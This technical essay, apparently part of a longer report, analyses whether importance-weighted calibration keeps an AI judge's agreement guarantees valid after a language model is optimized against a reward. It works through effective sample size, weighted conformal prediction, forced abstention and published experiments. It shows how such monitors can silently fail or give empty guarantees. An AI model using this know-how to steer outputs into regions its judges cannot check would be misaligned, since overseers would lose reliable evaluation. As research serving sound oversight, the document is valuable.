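Developers often train a model to raise its average reward (the score) while penalizing it for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL for short), which for whole answers is the average log-weight of the new policy's outputs:

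KL = Σ q(x) · log[q(x)/p(x)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a KL of 3.2 nats means that the new outputs have a geometric mean weight of about 24. The policy that makes the best possible trade-off between reward r(x) and penalty is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Statisticians call this *exponential tilting*. A smaller β allows more drift.

Suppose that rewards follow a normal distribution under the calibration policy, with standard deviation σ. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an answer's reward exceeds the mean, and let t = σ/β. Then

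w = exp(tz − t²/2)

Under the new policy, rewards are still normal with the same spread, but their mean is t standard deviations higher. The average log-weight of the new outputs, which is the KL divergence, is therefore t² − t²/2 = t²/2. The average squared weight under the calibration policy is exp(t²), or exp(2·KL). The usable fraction of the calibration data is the reciprocal, exp(−2·KL).

Best-of-n has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n when answers rarely repeat, and Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound otherwise. The table uses the same KL for both methods. Its last column is for a judge that compares two best-of-n answers.

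| n | KL (nats) | Labels left, best-of-n | Labels left, tilting at the same KL | Labels left, comparing two best-of-n answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 375 | 340 | 281 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 219 | 140 | 96 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 61 | 13 | 7 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 16 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Comparing two answers leaves less usable calibration data than scoring one because the weights multiply. If the new policy writes both answers independently, the pair's weight is the product of the two answers' weights, so the KL doubles and the usable fraction is squared. The judge in *Trust or Escalate* compares pairs of answers and needs at least 22 clean cases. If effective cases counted like ordinary ones, the largest usable n would be 44 for a judge that scores single answers and 9 for one that compares two optimized answers. If one answer in each pair is a fixed baseline, only the other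 answer's weight matters.

### Why the same KL leaves different amounts of data

At 3.17 nats, best-of-64 leaves the equivalent of 16 labels, and tilting leaves less than one. A developer could hardly detect this difference from the average reward, which rises by about 2.3 standard deviations with best-of-64 and 2.5 with tilting.

KL is less sensitive to very large weights than the usable fraction is. KL averages the logarithms of the weights, and a weight's logarithm increases by only 6.9 when the weight grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The usable fraction is one divided by the average weight of a new output, because averaging w² over the calibration policy is the same as averaging w over the new one.

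In best-of-64, the average new output has a weight of 32 and none has more than 64. Under tilting, the median weight is 24, but the average is 572, and about 11 percent of the new outputs have weights above 500. One such output in the calibration set would usually outweigh all the other cases combined.

The labelled answers also cover less of the tilted policy's output than of best-of-64's. In a typical calibration set, about 8 percent of best-of-64 winners have a higher quantile than all 500 labelled answers, compared with about 32 percent of the tilted policy's answers. A developer could get enough effective cases for best-of-64 by collecting some 210 more labels, since a total of 710 would give 22 effective cases. The tilted policy would need about 12,600 labels in total.

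A critic could fairly object that effective sample size overstates the damage here. Half of that average weight of 572 comes from 0.6 percent of the new policy's outputs, and an estimate that misses these rare outputs might still be good enough.

### How many labels would be enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, partly support this objection. They prove that an accurate weighted average needs roughly exp(KL) cases, which can be far fewer than the average squared weight. Their theorem requires absolute continuity and is sharp only if the log-weights of new outputs cluster tightly around their mean. If those log-weights typically deviate from the mean by s, a sample somewhat larger than exp(KL + s) is enough, and one somewhat smaller than exp(KL − s) is too small.

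One of their examples is the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, where the calibration data come from a fair coin and the new data from a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The KL is 8.2 nats, so the theorem's central figure for the number of cases needed is about 3,700. A calculation based on the variance gives 2.8 million.

The developer's 500 labels may not be enough for the tilted policy at 3.17 nats, even though exp(KL) is only 24. The standard deviation s of the log-weights is 2.5, nearly as large as the KL itself, so the range from exp(KL − s) to exp(KL + s) runs from 2 to about 300 cases.

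The developer also needs a disagreement rate that is accurate relative to its own small size. For this purpose Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem, in which the relevant KL covers only the new outputs that belong to the rare event. If the judge errs on 10 percent of new outputs, spread evenly over the weights, this multiplies the central figure by ten, to about 240, and the upper end of the range to about 3,000. Five hundred labels fall in between, where the theorem doesn't settle the matter. (Their explicit bound for 500 labels allows an average error of 48 percentage points on a true disagreement rate of 10 percent. They say they did not try to make the bounds tight enough for practitioners.)

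Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, close the gap between the theorem's upper and lower figures. They prove that, over a series of increasingly difficult problems, the relative error vanishes if and only if the weight of a random new output, divided by the number of cases, shrinks to zero. For a rare event, the weight is computed relative to the new policy restricted to that event. When the log-weights keep fluctuating like a normal distribution, as they do under tilting, exp(KL) cases are therefore too few, and the sample has to exceed exp(KL) by a factor that grows faster than the fluctuations. The result describes a limit, so it gives no exact number for a developer with 500 labels, but it counts against using exp(KL) as a safe minimum.

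Too small a sample can also make the judge look better than it is. Suppose training has tilted the policy to a KL of 10 nats, and the judge agrees with people on every answer whose weight is below 3,300 and disagrees on every answer above that. The calibration policy writes an answer above that weight with probability at most 1 in 3,300, so there is at least an 85 percent chance that the 500 labels include none. The weighted estimate of agreement is then 100 percent, while the true rate is 34 percent. Chatterjee and Diaconis use this construction to prove that the sample size requirement also applies when the developer rescales the weights.

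A guarantee for a finite calibration set usually depends on the average squared weight after all. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that this average is the exponential of another measure of divergence, the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is more sensitive to large weights than KL. Write d₂ for the average squared weight and M for the largest weight. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the weighted estimate by no more than

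2M·log(1/δ)/(3N) + √(2d₂·log(1/δ)/N)

The second term is the margin for a sample of size N/d₂, the population effective sample size. With 500 labels and δ = 0.1, the whole margin is 10 percentage points without shift, 16 for best-of-4, 32 for best-of-16 and 74 for best-of-64. The bound is loose, and the exact binomial test does much better without shift, so these figures are more useful for showing how quickly the margin grows than for setting limits on what a developer could certify.

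Cortes and colleagues also prove a bound for weights with no upper limit, as long as the average squared weight is finite, although the margin then shrinks more slowly as labels accumulate. For normal distributions, that average is finite only if the calibration data's standard deviation is more than about 71 percent of the new data's. In a simulated classification task, the learner improved fairly quickly when the ratio was 75 percent, but at 30 percent its error rate was still close to 50 percent after 5,000 examples. Optimization is perhaps less likely to cause this failure, because it tends to narrow a model's range of answers. In the tilting example, the spread stays the same and d₂ is finite, so the problem comes entirely from the shift in the mean.

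In *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) prove a guarantee for weighted conformal prediction that holds for most individual calibration sets, as the one in *Trust or Escalate* does. The main term in their margin is proportional to M/√N, so for best-of-n, doubling n requires four times as many labels to keep the margin the same. The bound of Cortes and colleagues requires about twice as many. On four public datasets, Pournaderi and Xiang found that coverage varied more between calibration sets after weighting.

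Developers can also use these results in reverse. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that a rule for how many cases a given divergence requires also limits how much divergence a given number of cases can support. With 500 labels, the exp(KL) rule gives a limit of 6.2 nats, which is optimistic. Requiring 22 effective cases lowers the limit to 2.8 nats for best-of-n and 1.6 nats for tilting.

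### How far language models drift in practice

These limits apply to whole answers, but researchers often measure drift per token. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), an analysis of models trained by reinforcement learning, converts per-token drift into whole-answer drift by adding up the expected KL at each token.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measures drift under direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Over eight training runs, the average KL from the reference model rose to 0.083 nats per token and then levelled off, ending at 0.082. The paper calls this drift mild, though it is nearly three times the 0.03 nats that Landesberg and Narayan used as their example of a tiny difference.

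At 0.082 nats per token, an answer reaches the tilting limit of 1.6 nats after about 19 tokens and the optimistic limit of 6.2 nats after about 76. A 500-token answer would have a KL of 41 nats, and even the exp(KL) rule would then require more than 10¹⁷ labels. These are rough extrapolations because the measurements come from reference answers to one information-extraction task, not from the trained model's own answers. The paper warns that drift may be larger on other tasks.

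Drift can be much smaller over a short stretch of training. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) studied reinforcement learning that reuses answers from earlier versions of the model. The KL between the current model and the versions that wrote the reused answers stayed around 0.002 throughout training with a moderate filter on which answers to reuse, but grew to many times that level with a loose filter. If the 0.002 figure is an average per token, a 500-token answer has a KL of about 1 nat, and 500 labels would still be worth about 68 under the tilting formula. Because the comparison is with recent versions, it is little evidence of how far the model drifted from its starting point. But it suggests that labels on a recent version's answers might still be useful after reweighting when labels on the original model's answers are not.

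Even these smaller gaps cause trouble when training language models. To save time, many systems update a model on answers from a slightly outdated version and correct the mismatch with importance weights. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of whole-answer weights grows exponentially with length, which makes the plain correction impractical. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses effective sample size to detect when a few answers dominate an update. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) shrinks the weights just enough to keep the effective sample size above a target. Engineers can accept the resulting bias if training becomes more stable, but a developer who wants a guarantee cannot ignore that bias so easily.

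The second premise, that optimization moves a model's outputs to where calibration cases are rare or absent, is too pessimistic for light optimization. Best-of-4 leaves 219 of the 500 labels, and best-of-16 leaves 61 if the judge scores answers one at a time. Under the tilting formula, training that keeps the KL of a whole answer below 1 nat also leaves enough labels to work with. A developer in this range has good reason to try reweighting if the invariance assumption holds.

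How large the weights can grow also depends on the reward. Suppose that answers either pass or fail a test, as in much training on mathematics and programming, and that the calibration policy passes 30 percent of the time on every prompt. If optimization changes only how often the model passes, no weight can exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however hard the developer optimizes, and at least 150 labels' worth of evidence remains. But on prompts where the calibration policy passed once in a thousand attempts, the weight of a passing answer can reach 1,000, and those may be the prompts on which the developer most wanted the model to improve.

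The premise looks much stronger for long answers from a heavily trained model, at least if the weights are computed from complete texts. Some of the measured drift is probably harmless. For example, a new habit of opening with a greeting adds to the KL even if it never misleads the judge. Computing the weights from a rougher description of the answers would leave out such changes, and the KL of that description cannot exceed that of the full text, but the guarantee would then depend on the stronger form of the invariance assumption.

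## When the weighted threshold forces the judge to abstain

Effective sample size describes the whole calibration set, but a judge decides about one output at a time, and that output's weight matters too. A very large weight means that the calibration policy hardly ever wrote such an output. Weighted conformal prediction then raises the threshold for that output, if necessary to infinity.

### The mass at infinity

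With 500 calibration cases and a 90 percent target, ordinary split conformal prediction takes the 451st smallest score as its threshold. Tibshirani and colleagues keep this idea but change how much each case counts. Write w₁ to w₅₀₀ for the calibration weights and w(x) for the weight of the new output. Each calibration score gets the share

wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w₅₀₀ + w(x))

and a score of infinity gets the share that remains, which is w(x) divided by the same total. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach 90 percent.

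To see why this works, suppose someone can see all 501 cases with their human labels but doesn't know which one is new. If the two policies were identical, every case would be equally likely to be the new one. Under a shift, a case with weight 10 is ten times as likely to be the new one as a case with weight 1. The new case's score is therefore a random draw from the 501 scores, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and it falls at or below the 90 percent point at least 90 percent of the time. But the developer can't compute that score without a human label for the new case. Placing the new case's share of the weight at infinity is the cautious choice, and Tibshirani and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds.

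With equal weights, infinity gets a share of 1/501 and the rule is the ordinary one. With unequal weights, infinity can get more than 10 percent. The calibration scores then never add up to 90 percent, the threshold is infinite, and the prediction set contains both answer A and answer B. This happens when

w(x) > α/(1 − α) · (w₁ + … + w₅₀₀)

If the 500 calibration weights average one, they sum to 500. With α = 0.1, the judge must then abstain on any output whose weight exceeds 500/9, or about 56.

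This condition depends only on how the two policies differ and on how many labels the developer has, so a judge that always agreed with people would abstain on exactly the same outputs as one that guessed.

### How many optimized outputs exceed the limit

In best-of-n sampling no weight exceeds n, so the weights in best-of-16 stay well below the limit of 56. With best-of-64, the judge must abstain on winners above roughly the 99.8th percentile of the calibration policy's scores, which is about 13 percent of winners. With best-of-256, it must abstain on about 78 percent of winners. In both cases it abstains on the highest-scoring outputs, which are the ones the developer was optimizing for.

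The next table extends the calculation to the other two cases from the previous section: a policy trained towards a reward until it reaches the same KL divergence, and a judge that compares two best-of-n answers, whose weights are multiplied together. The calculation assumes 500 calibration weights that average one.

| n | KL (nats) | No verdict, best-of-n | No verdict, tilting at the same KL | No verdict, comparing two best-of-n answers |
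|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 0% | 13% | 48% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 13% | 37% | 93% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 78% | 57% | 99% |

Tilting does more damage than best-of-n at first, because a few of its outputs have very large weights. At 4.55 nats, best-of-n does more damage, because tilting also leaves more outputs with small weights.

These percentages depend on which outputs are drawn for calibration. For best-of-64, the sum of 500 weights has a standard deviation of about 125. A developer whose weights add up to 375 gets no verdict on 35 percent of winners. If the weights add up to 625, the developer gets a verdict on every winner, because no winner's weight reaches the limit of 69. For tilting and for pairs of answers, the weights are more skewed and add up to less than 500 in most calibration sets, so the typical developer would see somewhat more abstentions than the table shows.

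A weight below the limit doesn't ensure a verdict either. If the calibration weights add up to 500, the calibration cases whose true label scores above the threshold may have a combined weight of at most 50 − 0.9·w(x). This maximum is about 49 for an output of weight 1 and about 21 for a typical best-of-64 winner, which has a weight of 32.

Around nine of the 500 labelled cases have weights above 21, and each of these weights exceeds the allowance by itself. The threshold for this winner must therefore be at least as high as the highest true-label score among those nine cases. If the judge picked the wrong answer in one of them with a confidence of 0.95, it has to abstain on the new winner unless its confidence is above 0.95. A judge that disagrees with people 10 percent of the time has a 61 percent chance of at least one disagreement in nine cases. Whether the judge abstains on a typical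 optimized output therefore depends mostly on about nine of the 500 labels.

### A true guarantee with nothing in it

If the weights are known exactly and the invariance assumption holds, the theorem still guarantees that the prediction set contains the human label at least 90 percent of the time. For outputs beyond the limit, the set always contains the human label because it contains every label.

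Unweighted conformal prediction also has an upper bound on coverage. If there are no ties, the coverage probability with 500 cases is at most 1/501 above the target, so the sets cannot be much more conservative than necessary. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that a useful upper bound of this kind does not seem possible with weights unless the weights are restricted, because a single case can hold a large share of the total weight. Coverage can then be far above the 90 percent target, and the judge abstains more often than the target requires.

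These automatic successes also allow more errors among the remaining verdicts. With best-of-256, the judge could disagree with people on 46 percent of the outputs within the limit and still have an overall miss rate of only 10 percent.

A recent result suggests there is limited room for a cleverer rule to do better with the same labels. In *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, Li (2026) assumes the weights are known and looks for the rule with the smallest prediction sets on average under the new distribution. The best rule ranks labels by their true probability given the case. This ranking doesn't depend on the weights, so a developer doesn't have to adapt the judge's scores to the shift. But the calibration step, where the mass at infinity comes from, still depends on the weights, even if the developer knows exactly how likely a person is to choose each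 answer.

Li's optimal rule differs from the one above in using a random number to decide borderline cases. For an output of weight 100, the ordinary threshold always returns both labels. The randomized rule can drop a label with a probability of up to 60 percent, but the probability is that high only if the label looks less plausible than every true label in the calibration set. At a weight of 1,000, the maximum is 15 percent. As the weight grows further, the probability approaches 10 percent, the permitted error rate, for every label, plausible or not. The rule is then dropping labels at random, which provides no information about the output. A judge using this rule could therefore give a verdict on an answer in one run and abstain on the same answer in the next.

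Li proves optimality among rules that are valid for every distribution that satisfies weighted exchangeability. A rule that assumed more about how people label the new outputs could return smaller sets, but the developer would have to justify the extra assumption.

### Guarantees for the calibration set in hand

The guarantee discussed so far is *marginal*, meaning that it holds on average over possible calibration sets. *Trust or Escalate* gives a stronger, *calibration-conditional* guarantee, which holds for the calibration set actually drawn with probability at least 1 − δ.

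Even without a shift, ordinary conformal prediction falls short of its target for about half of all large calibration sets, as Pournaderi (2026) notes in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*. The shortfall is usually small. With 500 labels and a 10 percent target, the actual miss rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Weighting makes this variation much larger. The paper gives a large-sample formula for the weighted threshold, in a simplified form that leaves out the mass at infinity. For best-of-64, the formula gives a standard deviation of 8 to 10 percentage points, depending on whether the judge's errors cluster among the heavily weighted outputs. One developer could have a miss rate near zero and another a rate above 20 percent, and neither could tell from the marginal guarantee which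 rate they had.

One way to get the stronger guarantee under a shift is *rejection sampling*, which Park and colleagues use. It discards calibration cases at random, with probabilities set by their weights, so that the exact binomial bound applies to the rest.

If the maximum weight is B, about N/B of N cases remain on average, or 8 of 500 for best-of-64. The binomial test needs 22 cases without a disagreement to certify 90 percent agreement, and the chance that at least 22 remain is below one in 10,000. With eight cases and no disagreements, the highest agreement the test can certify is 75 percent.

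Best-of-16 leaves more surviving cases, 31 on average, but the test allows a disagreement only when at least 38 survive. In most draws, then, every surviving verdict has to match the human's. A judge that agrees with people 95 percent of the time and accepts every case would pass a little more than one time in five. A stricter confidence threshold might raise its agreement rate, but would leave even fewer cases to count.

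Because the draw is random, two developers with identical data can also end up with different thresholds, as Pournaderi observes. The proof by Park and colleagues assumes a single draw, and its δ already includes the chance that this draw is misleading. A developer who repeated the draw until the judge passed would lose the guarantee.

### What newer methods improve

Pournaderi asks whether a calibration-conditional guarantee is possible without discarding labels. The method uses every case with its weight and then raises the target by a safety margin, for instance from 90 to 96 percent. If the margin reaches α (10 percentage points in this example), the raised target is 100 percent or more and the method returns every label, an outcome Pournaderi calls infeasible.

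The earlier bound by Pournaderi and Xiang contained an unknown constant, so it could not certify any particular threshold. The new bounds have no unknown constant and are much tighter. With weights up to 4, a 95 percent target and δ = 0.05, one of them gives a usable result with about 1,100 labels, while a cruder bound needs 9,600.

In its most important term, the proof also replaces the maximum weight with the average weight among the fraction α of new cases where weights are highest. Pournaderi's example is a subgroup that makes up 0.05 percent of the old data and 1 percent of the new. Its weight is 21, so rejection sampling keeps only one case in 21. But the average weight over the highest-weight 5 percent of new cases is 5.2, and the variance that determines the margin is a quarter of its worst-case value.

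This is a real gain, but it arises because the subgroup is smaller than the permitted error rate. If the judge misjudged every output in a group that makes up 1 percent of the total, a 95 percent guarantee could still hold. The method can be lenient about such a group because the guarantee doesn't depend on getting it right. (With 500 labels, the calibration set would most likely contain no case from the subgroup at all.)

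Optimization tends to produce the opposite pattern, in which large weights are common among the new outputs. In best-of-64, the tenth of winners with the largest weights average 61, close to the maximum of 64, so replacing the maximum with the average gains almost nothing. The table shows the largest n at which a judge that never disagreed with people could still pass under each of four calibration-conditional methods, applied to best-of-n with 500 labels, a 90 percent target and δ = 0.1.

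| Method | Largest n |
|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, if the average number of cases survives | 22 |
| No weights, but an error limit of α/B on the old data | 21 |
| Pournaderi's raised target | 10 |
| Weighted test with an empirical Bernstein bound | 7 |

The second method is a simple baseline that Park and colleagues also propose. If no weight exceeds B, the error rate on new outputs is at most B times the rate on old ones, so the developer can certify a rate of α/B on the old data. The fourth is a test by Almeida and colleagues that Pournaderi includes in the comparison. It adds a margin proportional to B to the weighted disagreement rate, and for best-of-64 that margin is about 90 percentage points even if the judge has made no mistakes. Pournaderi's method performs poorly here because 500 calibration labels are too few for it. It does better with large calibration sets and with weights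 that are high only for a small group. For best-of-64, it needs about 3,050 calibration labels before it stops returning every possible label, while rejection sampling needs about 1,400.

Pournaderi proves a lower bound that limits how much of this loss a better method could recover if it sets one threshold for all cases. For any such rule, there is a distribution of scores on which the error rate must vary between calibration sets at least in proportion to √(d₂·α(1 − α)/N), where d₂ is the average squared weight. Apart from a constant factor, N/d₂ unweighted labels would give the same variation. This number, called the population effective sample size, is 16 for best-of-64, which is twice what rejection sampling keeps but still short of 22.

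When the new policy produces only a fraction 1/B of the calibration policy's outputs, in the same relative proportions, every weight is either 0 or B. Then d₂ equals B, and the loss from rejection sampling is unavoidable. This is clear without the theorem, because only the labels with positive weight apply to outputs the new policy produces.

### Requiring a minimum acceptance rate

None of these guarantees ensures that the judge handles a reasonable share of cases. Liu and colleagues' procedure certifies a maximum error rate together with a minimum acceptance rate. It runs two tests on each confidence threshold in a fixed list. One uses the weighted labels to put an upper limit on the error rate among accepted cases, and the other puts a lower limit on the acceptance rate. The second test needs neither labels nor weights, because the developer can run the system on unlabelled new cases and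 count how many it accepts. If no threshold passes both tests, the procedure issues no certificate.

The minimum acceptance rate prevents the judge from accepting only easy cases. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 5 percent of one group of outputs, which makes up 60 percent of the total, and on 30 percent of the rest. It can accept the whole first group and some of the second, but its disagreement rate on accepted outputs reaches the 10 percent limit once it accepts 75 percent of the total. No number of labels can justify a higher acceptance rate. A required rate just below 75 percent is achievable, but certifying it takes many labels because the developer has to show that the disagreement rate is below 10 percent when it is only slightly below.

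Liu and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of this gap. In the example, their formula gives, up to a constant factor, about 700 labels for a required rate of 60 percent, 7,000 for 70 percent and 29,000 for 72.5 percent. Their simulations agree with the theory, and in the main set the number of labels scaled as the gap to the power of −2.002. The proof of this lower bound uses two situations in which the old and new distributions are identical. Part of the labelling requirement therefore has nothing to do with importance weighting, and a developer would face it even with labels from the new policy.

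A shift with unknown weights also faces a much harder obstacle, the impossibility result described earlier. That result applies even if the developer knows that no weight exceeds 2, and even with a generous margin. In the example constructed for it, the targets are an error rate of at most 50 percent and an acceptance rate of at least 50 percent, when 75 percent acceptance would be achievable. However many labelled and unlabelled cases are available, a valid procedure will refuse at least half the time in some situation of this kind. This seems to be because exact inputs hardly ever repeat. The developer can count how many new outputs the judge accepts, but cannot tell from a finite sample whether the new policy favors the ones that the judge gets wrong.

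Liu and colleagues' practical version therefore relies on fixed categories within which the weight is constant, and estimates one weight for each. They compared it with a version given the exact weights, using 1,024 simulated settings with at least 1,000 repetitions each. Neither version issued a false certificate, but the one with exact weights issued certificates in 583 settings and the one with estimated weights in only 8.

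The methods without a joint guarantee did worse. A weighted conformal procedure issued certificates in 40 settings and had a statistically significant excess of false ones in all 40. The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues concerns coverage probability, not the error rate among accepted cases, so these failures don't reveal a defect in it, but they do show the risk of using one guarantee in place of the other. A procedure that treated the estimates as correct issued certificates in every setting, with significant violations in 662.

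In one setting, the version with known weights always issued a certificate from 16,384 samples, labelled and unlabelled together, while the version with estimated weights needed 1,048,576. The two versions also differ in some other details, so estimating the weights multiplies the number of samples needed by at most 64. With about a million samples, the version with estimated weights always succeeded with 4 categories, succeeded 72 percent of the time with 8, and never succeeded with 16 or more. A developer who describes outputs in more detail, to make the assumption about the weights more believable, therefore needs more samples. The procedure also cannot detect when that assumption is false. It issued false certificates when Liu and colleagues deliberately made the weights vary with the errors within categories.

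In their test on real data, which moved from SQuAD to news questions, they asked for at most 10 percent errors and at least 60 percent acceptance. The procedure refused in all 2,000 runs, 1,000 for each of two language models. Using the labels for the news questions, they later estimated that at 10 percent errors the weaker model could have answered about 5 percent of the questions and the stronger one about 21 percent. The refusals were therefore correct, and more labels would not have changed them. The experiment is evidence that the procedure refuses when the targets cannot be met, but it is weak evidence about missing calibration data. The face-value procedure, by contrast, approved the weaker model in 99.9 percent of runs, and the actual error rate was 27.8 percent.

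### Weights among the accepted outputs

Liu and colleagues also find that effective sample size can be the wrong measure of difficulty, because it includes weights on outputs that the judge never accepts. In one family of 640 simulated settings, the number of labels their practical procedure needed had a rank correlation of 0.026 with effective sample size over the whole calibration set and 0.936 with a similar measure restricted to accepted cases. The evidence beyond that family is mixed. In a second family, the correlation with the restricted measure was 0.503, partly because a quarter of the settings hit the maximum sample size, and the version with known weights did not support the finding.

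Suppose the calibration policy writes answers in an unusual format 1 percent of the time and the new policy does so 20 percent of the time. Of 500 labelled answers, 5 then have a weight of 20 and 495 have a weight of 0.81. The effective sample size of the full set is 108, whichever answers the judge accepts. If the judge abstains on the unusual format and accepts the rest, the accepted answers all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 495. But if it accepts the unusual answers and only 50 of the others, the effective sample size of the accepted answers is about 10.

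A developer can sometimes keep the guarantee by having the judge abstain on the kind of output whose weights are large. Here the judge would abstain on 20 percent of the new outputs, and whether that is acceptable depends on the minimum acceptance rate. If that minimum is 75 percent, abstaining works, provided the judge is good enough on the rest. If it is 90 percent, the judge has to accept at least half of these unusual answers, and a large part of the evidence then comes from their 5 labels.

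### What happened when researchers optimized proteins

The clearest experiments on weighted prediction sets under increasing optimization come from biology. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) consider an engineer who measures some proteins, trains a model to predict a property such as brightness, and then uses the model to propose better proteins. They construct prediction sets for the true value of that property in each proposed protein.

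The proposals depend on the labelled data, because the engineer chose them with a model trained on those data. This dependence is called *feedback covariate shift*, and it violates the independence that the standard weighted method assumes. Computing each weight differently restores the guarantee. The weight for each labelled protein is based on which proposals the engineer would have made if that protein had been the new case and the proposal had been part of the training data. Where there is an efficient way to compute these weights, it requires fitting one more model than there are labelled proteins.

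The simpler solution is to keep some labelled data out of training, so that the standard method applies again. A developer who used the same human labels to train a reward model and to calibrate the judge would create the same kind of dependence, and could avoid it the same way.

These experiments suit importance weighting unusually well. The researchers choose the distribution of proposals and often know the distribution of the original proteins, so they can calculate the weights or estimate them well. The invariance assumption is also safe, because a protein's brightness doesn't depend on who proposed it.

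The first experiment used 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all with measured brightness. Fannjiang and colleagues trained on 96, 192 or 384 randomly chosen variants and drew proposals with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). This is the previous section's exponential tilting with λ in place of 1/β, so a larger λ means harder optimization. Over 2,000 repetitions per setting, the intervals for blue fluorescence contained the true value close to the target 90 percent of the time, and at most 92.4 percent.

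But the intervals widened as λ increased. Most original variants had a brightness below 0.5, and at λ = 4 many proposals began to reach about 1.5. With 96 labels, many intervals at λ = 4 covered the entire range of brightness in the data, and the same happened with 192 labels at λ = 6. The guarantee held, but those intervals did not narrow down a proposal's brightness within that range.

Increasing the number of labels to 384 helped. For blue fluorescence, harder optimization kept raising the chance that the whole interval exceeded the brightness of one of the two parent proteins, up to the largest λ tested. For red fluorescence, that chance fell once λ exceeded 2 even though the model's predictions kept rising, so an engineer could not have detected the decline from the predictions alone.

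The second experiment had far more data. It examined how well the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy packages its genetic contents. The researchers trained a neural network on more than seven million labelled sequences and calibrated on 10,000 others. With 10,000 calibration weights averaging one, the limit for the ordinary threshold rises from 56 to about 1,111.

For λ between 1 and 4, almost no prediction sets were infinite and the average size of the finite ones hardly grew, while the predicted quality of the proposals improved steadily. Reweighting therefore succeeded under moderate optimization. From λ = 5, both the share of infinite sets and the average size of the finite ones rose, and at λ = 7 more than 17 percent of the proposals had an infinite set. The share of sets containing the true value stayed close to 90 percent throughout, so a researcher monitoring only that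 share would have missed the change.

Fannjiang and colleagues treat the growing sets as useful information and suggest using them to choose λ, which would be 4 or 5 in this case. In effect, this limits the optimization instead of repairing the guarantee afterwards. They also expect the problem to be typical of design, because optimizing is meant to reach regions where the original data are thin. Their calibration set was 20 times the size of the 500-label developer's, and their sequences varied at only seven positions in the protein. A language model's answers can vary at every token, so a developer should expect to reach the limit after much lighter optimization.

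## Why a healthy effective sample size can hide missing data

The protein researchers had a warning that they were optimizing too hard, because their prediction sets grew. A developer who looks only at the weights of the labelled cases may get no warning. The third premise of the argument against reweighting is that the weights concentrate on a few cases, and effective sample size is the usual measure of this. But a heavily weighted case can lower the effective sample size only if it is in the calibration set.

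### A region that 500 labels miss

Suppose half of the new policy's outputs fall in a region that the calibration policy reaches once in 10,000 outputs. An output in that region has a weight of 0.5/0.0001, or 5,000. Outside it, the new policy produces outputs in the same relative proportions as the calibration policy, so each has a weight of about 0.5. As before, a calibration sample of 500 labelled outputs will include none from this region about 95 percent of the time.

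The developer then has 500 cases with a weight of 0.5 each, and the effective sample size is the full 500. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that the formula reaches this maximum only when all observed weights are equal. Here they are equal because half of the new policy's output is missing from the data. The population version of the formula, which also counts outputs the calibration policy could have written but didn't, gives 0.2.

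If the judge disagrees with people on 5 percent of outputs outside the region and 45 percent inside it, the true disagreement rate is 25 percent. After the weights are rescaled to average one, the weighted estimate is about 5 percent, with an estimated standard error of about one percentage point.

In most of the remaining 5 percent of calibration sets, exactly one case comes from the region. Its weight is much larger than all the others combined, so the effective sample size drops to 1.1. Such a set is more informative than one that misses the region, because it has one label for the region that makes up half of the new policy's outputs. A developer who dismissed the 1.1 as bad luck and drew a new set would be selecting for sets that miss the region.

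Chatterjee and Diaconis use essentially the same construction. Their N outputs are equally likely under the original distribution, but one of them makes up half of the new distribution. The weighted average becomes accurate only when the number of cases is much larger than N.

They also prove that the estimated variance is a flawed test of whether a sample is large enough. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance is probably below it, whatever the two distributions are. Some problems need far more cases than that, so samples that are too small must sometimes pass the test. The theorem is mainly a proof of principle, because its upper bound on that sample size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1. In their more practical coin-tossing example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small from one draw to a million, including at sample sizes where the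 true error was large.

*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) describes how simulations of rare events can go wrong in the same way. A simulation may produce many examples of the event, all with moderate weights, and never reach the region where the event is most probable. The estimate is then too low, although its sample variance looks fine. Choi and Glynn show that, for sums of independent random variables, such a sample estimates the probability of a smaller event contained in the intended one. Similarly, the judge's 5 percent is an accurate disagreement rate for the half of the outputs that the labels represent.

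### What the average weight reveals

As with impossible outputs, the gap lowers the average weight, which is 0.5 instead of 1 across the 500 observed cases. But when the region is only rare, the shortfall ends as soon as one case from it appears, which in this example raises the average to 10.5.

Some theory supports this check. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a sample far smaller than exp(KL) fails by showing that it gets the weighted average of the constant 1 wrong, and that average is the average weight. So if the sample is much too small, the average weight is unlikely to be close to one.

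*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) lists three signs that importance weighting is working: an effective sample size close to the number of cases, narrow confidence intervals and an average weight close to one. The constructed case shows the first two signs but not the third. Rescaling the weights to average one changes every weight of 0.5 to 1, and all three signs then look ideal.

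Rescaling often reduces variance and lets developers use weights that they know only up to a constant. They can record the average weight before rescaling. This works if each weight is a ratio of two complete probabilities, but not if the weight comes from a formula such as exp(r/β) without its normalizing constant, because the average is then arbitrary.

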